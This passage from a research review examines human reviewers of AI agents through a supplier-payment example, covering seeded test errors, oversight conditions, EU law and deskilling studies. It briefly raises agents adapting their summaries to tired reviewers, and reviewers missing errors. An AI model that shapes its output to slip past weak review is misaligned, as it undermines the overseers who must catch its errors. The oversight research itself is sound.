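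Testing may also improve performance for a while. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said that an unexpected failure suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Practice could explain part of the rise. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it supports little beyond spreading tests out.

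### The inventory of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

Mitchell and colleagues call seeded errors "canaries" and include them in an inventory of ways to support reviewers. It has six categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Example for the payment reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view first, choosing whether to see the AI's answer, answering questions, verifying before consequential steps | Enter the number of confirmed account changes before the run appears |
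| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone, batch review, automated checks, better displays | See thirty-nine routine payments together and the changed account separately |
| Behavioural monitoring | Review times, rates of disagreement, requests for evidence, seeded errors, audits | Receive one false change of account a month |
| Training and exercises | Unaided work, practice in evaluating AI output, learning to notice one's own fatigue | Study past invoice frauds |
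| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Hand over the checkpoint after a fixed period |
| Role design | Suitable expertise, separation from those who benefit, incentives that reward scrutiny | Report to internal audit instead of the manager who wants invoices paid quickly |

The inventory collects ideas from earlier research, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test it. They mark two of the monitoring mechanisms as their own new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other looks for changes in the agent's writing as its reviewer tires, such as more confident or more easily skimmed summaries, which might mean that the agent is adapting to weak review. Neither has experimental support yet. Canaries have a longer history, but Mitchell and colleagues classify them as helping judgement only indirectly. A missed canary helps only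 if it leads to a break, a change of reviewer or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but reply that a tired reviewer will not read a better log, and that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of necessary knowledge. In the experiments on approval screens, better displays reduced unsafe approvals but still left many, which fits this answer.

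The other objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on future advances, while safety rules require oversight now. They add that careless approvals can distort an agent's training, so developers should check approvals against an independent measure of review quality. One such measure could be the share of errors planted on purpose that reviewers catch.

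Neither reply addresses a harder alternative, which is to give the decision to a separate program that catches more errors than people do, as Claude Code's classifier did with clearly dangerous commands. The inventory includes automated checks only as a supplement to human review.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Reviewers with a minimum review time will wait until the time is up, and reviewers with a quota of rejections will reject sound payments. If seeded errors have a recognisable style, staff can learn to spot that style instead of fraud. Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks. It would be sensible to report results for the team, delete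 individual records after a short time and keep them out of decisions about pay.

### Conditions that make good review impossible

When a reviewer misses a seeded error, the easy conclusion is that they were careless. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to look for other causes. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

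- **Causal power** means that the person can really change what happens.
- **Epistemic access** means that they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control** means that they can choose an action and carry it through, which requires attention and a fit state of mind.
- **Fitting intentions** means that they want to reduce the risk.

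These conditions come from philosophical and legal analysis, not from an experiment. The paper deliberately leaves some of their terms, such as "sufficient", vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A company therefore cannot use the definition to determine in advance whether its reviewer knows enough, but the definition does help it identify what went wrong.

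Workload is the simplest cause to check. If each call to a supplier takes ten minutes and twelve changed accounts arrive in an hour, the reviewer has two hours of work for every hour of the shift, and even a diligent reviewer can't keep up. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and causal power, since a person may not have time to understand a warning or act on it. Exhaustion weakens self-control, and so does a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. Breaks and rotation address both. Better job design may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying, motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely.

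Expertise in the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the coding study, people who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. How much they had used AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern is a reason to put an experienced accounts clerk at the payment checkpoint instead of whoever in the office uses agents most.

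A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A "Reject" button is a pseudo-option if a manager routinely releases the rejected payments. The company can check for this by counting how many rejections are overturned and recording who overturns them.

People who benefit from approval make poor reviewers, even when they are honest. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the AI that ranks them. These duties can conflict, because correcting the unfairness may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants from the Joint Research Centre experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals saw themselves as representing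 their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, both of which an employer can supply.

Some reviewers are blamed for outcomes they had no power to prevent. Under the definition used by Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a reviewer who could not refuse does not become responsible by approving. People seem to perceive their own role in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than those with a choice. Employers who give reviewers responsibility without power may therefore weaken the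 sense of ownership that careful checking depends on.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as policing, courts and welfare. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, some left the final decision to a person, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the policies relied on the assumption that people can oversee these algorithms effectively, which most research contradicted.

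He argues that the resulting harm goes beyond missed errors, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and gives its makers someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

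Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make up for missing evidence.

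Green's reading of the research is somewhat too bleak for agents in general. Much of it concerns predictions that a reviewer can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas someone reviewing a payment can call the supplier. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare system in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he thinks forcing functions and similar designs may bring some improvement. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on the subject as conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, which is a good reason to accept Green's main demand. A company can run a seeded test before it gives an agent access to its bank account, and withhold access if reviewers catch too few errors.

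### What the law and official guidance require

European law requires effective oversight but does not specify how to prove it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that "high-risk" systems allow people to oversee them effectively during use. These systems include many tools for hiring and credit decisions, but probably not an agent that pays suppliers. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

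These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as employment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 14. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

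Sterz and colleagues, writing about the near-final text, read "effectively" as a minimum standard for oversight, but conclude that the article is too vague to settle whether a particular arrangement meets it. That leaves the question to technical standards and the courts. The list of abilities doesn't set a catch rate or call for seeded errors. The duty on automation bias is especially hard to test, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the requirement will be difficult to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

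Data protection law comes closer to examining what reviewers do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing, so a company may need to show that a person was really involved. Green describes guidance in which European regulators in 2018 and the UK Information Commissioner's Office in 2020 told reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation alongside all other relevant information. Under this guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

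That warning would flag a reviewer who approves decisions without checking them, but it would also flag a careful reviewer of an accurate system. Green objects that urging reviewers to override more often does not help when people tend to override the wrong decisions. A catch rate and a false-alarm rate would give a regulator much better evidence, but the guidance he describes calls for neither.

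Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, so it cannot require companies to prove anything about their reviewers. A wider group of researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026. In the resulting report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name human oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They acknowledge that the evidence for these principles varies considerably, and they set research priorities rather than legal duties. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to test if their reviewers would stop the fortieth payment.

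## Keeping the reviewer's skill over time

A reviewer who would stop the fortieth payment today probably learned the job by processing invoices by hand, and so knows how the packaging supplier usually writes, when its invoices arrive and what a genuine change of bank looks like. After a year of approving what the agent prepares, they may remember less of this, and a replacement hired after the agent was introduced may never have learned it. The knowledge the checkpoint depends on can disappear even if the checkpoint itself doesn't change. This is the irony of automation on a scale of months, and taking a break doesn't reverse it the way it relieves fatigue within a session.

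### Experienced doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' unaided work at four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then chose at random which colonoscopies would use AI, so the doctors kept working both with and without it.

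The research review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced, although the later patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not. A change in the patients, the season or the centres' workload could therefore explain some of the fall, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) collects further criticisms. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting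 the bowel. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become less skilled.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

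| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial was not precise enough to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower limit, their detection rate would fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

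The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing their ability. The effect would still matter to a company whose reviewer works with an agent every week, because the reviewer's situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

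The medical evidence is mildly encouraging for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

### Learning a new skill with AI

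A programming study provides stronger evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, while the rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

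The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find what is wrong with a piece of code, as a person supervising a coding agent must. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately.

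The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it cannot show that experienced programmers lose what they already know. It also did not test whether people with lower quiz scores would miss more mistakes in an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave people less to do.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built better games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Afterwards, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent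 did worse, but this comparison is less reliable because the agent had affected the quality of the first version.

Understanding a particular piece of work is different from having a lasting skill. A reviewer can study a payment run they don't understand before approving it, but they may not know what to look for if they have never learned how invoice fraud works.

AI help may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had used AI did worse when they then worked without it, and were more likely to give up. Reviewers at the payment checkpoint need persistence too, because the supplier may not answer the first call.

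### Evidence over months and years

Most experiments test people within minutes of using AI. The studies that follow people for longer have weaker designs.

| Study | What it followed | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strömberg and colleagues | 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months | Higher homework scores but lower scores in closed-book exams after students adopted AI | Nobody assigned students to use AI |
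| Rani and colleagues | People discussing questions with an AI over four weeks | Better answers with AI, but no detectable improvement in the answers people gave before using it | No group worked without AI for the whole period |
| Codeforces study | 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 | Signs of AI use went with slower improvement in some groups but not in others | The researchers inferred AI use from practice records |

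The first two summaries come from *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), and the third comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). In the Codeforces data, programmers on the rosters of two major contests did not show the slower improvement. The paper suggests that people who qualify for contests without AI tend to use AI in addition to practice, while others use it in place of practice.

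*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also reports that skill declined over three rounds of questions, but it relies on people's confidence in their ability to solve problems and check answers. Confidence can fall while skill stays the same, so this is weak evidence of a decline in skill.

Together, these results give good reason to expect people to learn less when AI does the work for them. They do not establish how quickly an experienced reviewer's skill would decline, or whether it would decline enough to affect the catch rate.

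### Whether required reasoning prevents the loss

Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI and still learned a lot. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways participants worked with the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
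| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The table suggests that asking for explanations protects learning, but the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been better at learning. The slowest group also had the lowest score, which suggests that time spent is poor evidence of thought. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did not score notably higher than those who pasted it, so making a reviewer copy information probably teaches them little.

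Other studies have the same problem of self-selection. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used AI gained no reliable advantage when they later played a game without it. Those who often thought aloud to the AI did better than people who had never had its help, but they had chosen to think aloud. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was gone, but they too had chosen whether to ask.

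Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, avoided this problem by controlling what people saw. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. For each fact about nutrition, they answered one question before the AI's help, one with it and one afterwards. Learning was the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (1 − earlier score)

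Someone who improved from 50% to 67% would score 0.34. If the percentage fell, the formula divided the fall by the earlier percentage instead. The last column shows how much people in the same experiment learned when they had no AI and were told only whether they were right.

| Form of AI help | Learning with AI | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
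| The person answers first, then sees both | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate decisions, but only an explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than having no AI. The result held in a second sample. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation because they needed it to work out the answer. Answering first, which helps people form an independent view, did not help them learn. A company that makes reviewers record their judgement first therefore cannot assume that this will also maintain their skill.

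People learned just as well when they answered without AI and then saw whether they were right and why. This supports giving reviewers an explanation after each seeded error as well as the result. However, the study typically took about six minutes, its AI was always right, and people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations than others. It is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers would remember a month later.

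The most direct test of making people work through AI output had a disappointing result. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven exercises that students had to complete before using AI-generated code. In "Lead-and-Reveal", students explained what the next step should do before the software revealed that line. In "Trace-and-Predict", they predicted the values the code would produce.

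In the first study, 82 students practised with one of the exercises or none, then wrote code without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3%, compared with 31.5% for students with no exercise. With only about ten people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, 42 students tried improved versions of the two exercises.

| Exercise | Later score without AI | Time spent with the AI's code |
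|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 471 seconds |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 55.0% | 857 seconds |
| Trace-and-Predict | 64.3% | 1,251 seconds |

The differences in score were again not significant, and the apparent advantage of Lead-and-Reveal had disappeared. Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend Lead-and-Reveal mainly because students' confidence matched their ability better. The correlation between the two was 0.26 with Lead-and-Reveal and 0.16 with no exercise, but the researchers report no test of whether these correlations differ.

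Another exercise planted errors in the AI's code for students to find. The errors confused several students, and the group reported more frustration than students who had no exercise. This is a reason not to rely on planted errors as training unless someone explains the answers.

### Interfaces that leave some work to the person

If people learn by doing part of the work, an interface can deliberately leave some of it for them. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes. At its launch in 2025, Study Mode used questions and hints to lead students towards an answer. Claude Code's Learning mode asked the programmer to write some short pieces of code, while Explanatory mode did all the work and added comments about its choices.

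None of the experiments above tested these products. The nearest evidence is a study by Bastani and colleagues of nearly a thousand high school students learning mathematics, as described by Kazemitabaar and colleagues. Students with unrestricted AI did better than students without AI during practice, but worse once they lost access to it. A version with guardrails to protect learning largely avoided this harm. This result is encouraging for learning modes, but it doesn't show that they teach students more than they would have learned without AI.

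People may not choose such a mode. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent. Reviewing its edits carefully only partly made up for not writing the code. Students who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with. Even so, they scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

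In the payments office, the software could show the reviewer four ordinary invoices each week without the agent's result. The reviewer would match them to their purchase orders, then see the agent's answer and an explanation of any difference. At four minutes each, the invoices would take about 14 hours a year and produce 208 unaided decisions, enough to reveal a large decline in skill. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but having to reach the conclusion themselves helped people learn in the meal experiment.

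### Regular work without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues include regular unaided work in their inventory and also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They do not say how often people need to practise.

The Polish study suggests caution about this remedy. Its doctors kept doing many colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in them still fell. If the fall was real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it over three months. If it came from reduced attention, more practice may be the wrong remedy. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

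Suppose the company nevertheless has its reviewer process one payment run by hand every three months. At four minutes for each of forty invoices, this takes less than 11 hours a year. It keeps the reviewer familiar with the suppliers and the records, and lets the company keep paying invoices if the agent breaks down. But if each run contains one changed account, and one change in a hundred is fraudulent, the reviewer has only about a 4% chance of meeting a fraud in four runs. Practising the ordinary work does little to maintain the ability to spot rare fraud, so the company also needs exercises based on real cases.

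New staff need a different arrangement because they don't yet have the skill to maintain. They could process invoices by hand for their first few months, with a colleague explaining their mistakes, before they are allowed to approve payments. Shen and Tamkin's results support learning the basics without AI doing the work, but the small study of trainee doctors suggests that this may not be necessary for every skill.

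### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some loss of skill is harmless. Few people need to do long division quickly, and Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, that linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. They consider it an open question whether generative AI will follow this pattern. Unlike a calculator, which leaves its user to decide what to calculate, an AI system can take over the reasoning as well.

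Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt by arguing that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That is a prediction, and the Norwegian results are at least compatible with people recovering whatever they lose. But a company cannot rely on its reviewers adapting if they never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

When an automated check catches more errors than people do, training every reviewer to match it would waste their time. The company would still need a few people who can decide what the check should detect, test it and investigate its failures. For the decisions that stay with a person, only some of the old job's skills are worth protecting.

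| Skill | Does the payment reviewer still need it? |
|---|---|
| Typing in invoices and adding up totals | No. Software does this more reliably. |
| Matching ordinary invoices to orders | Some. The reviewer must be able to recognise a bad match and cover for the agent when it is unavailable. |
| Working out why something does not fit | Yes. A check can flag a mismatch without finding its cause. |
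| Confirming a claim outside the agent's material | Yes. The reviewer must know whom to call and which records a fraudster could have changed. |
| Knowing what the company has agreed to | Yes. Some agreements and exceptions may never reach the agent's records. |

Research on pilots supports giving priority to diagnosis. Margondai and colleagues report that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Asking the reviewer to find out why a payment does not add up, without the agent's explanation, would therefore be a better quarterly exercise than typing invoices.

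The company should measure these skills with the agent switched off, because good results with AI can be misleading. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it.
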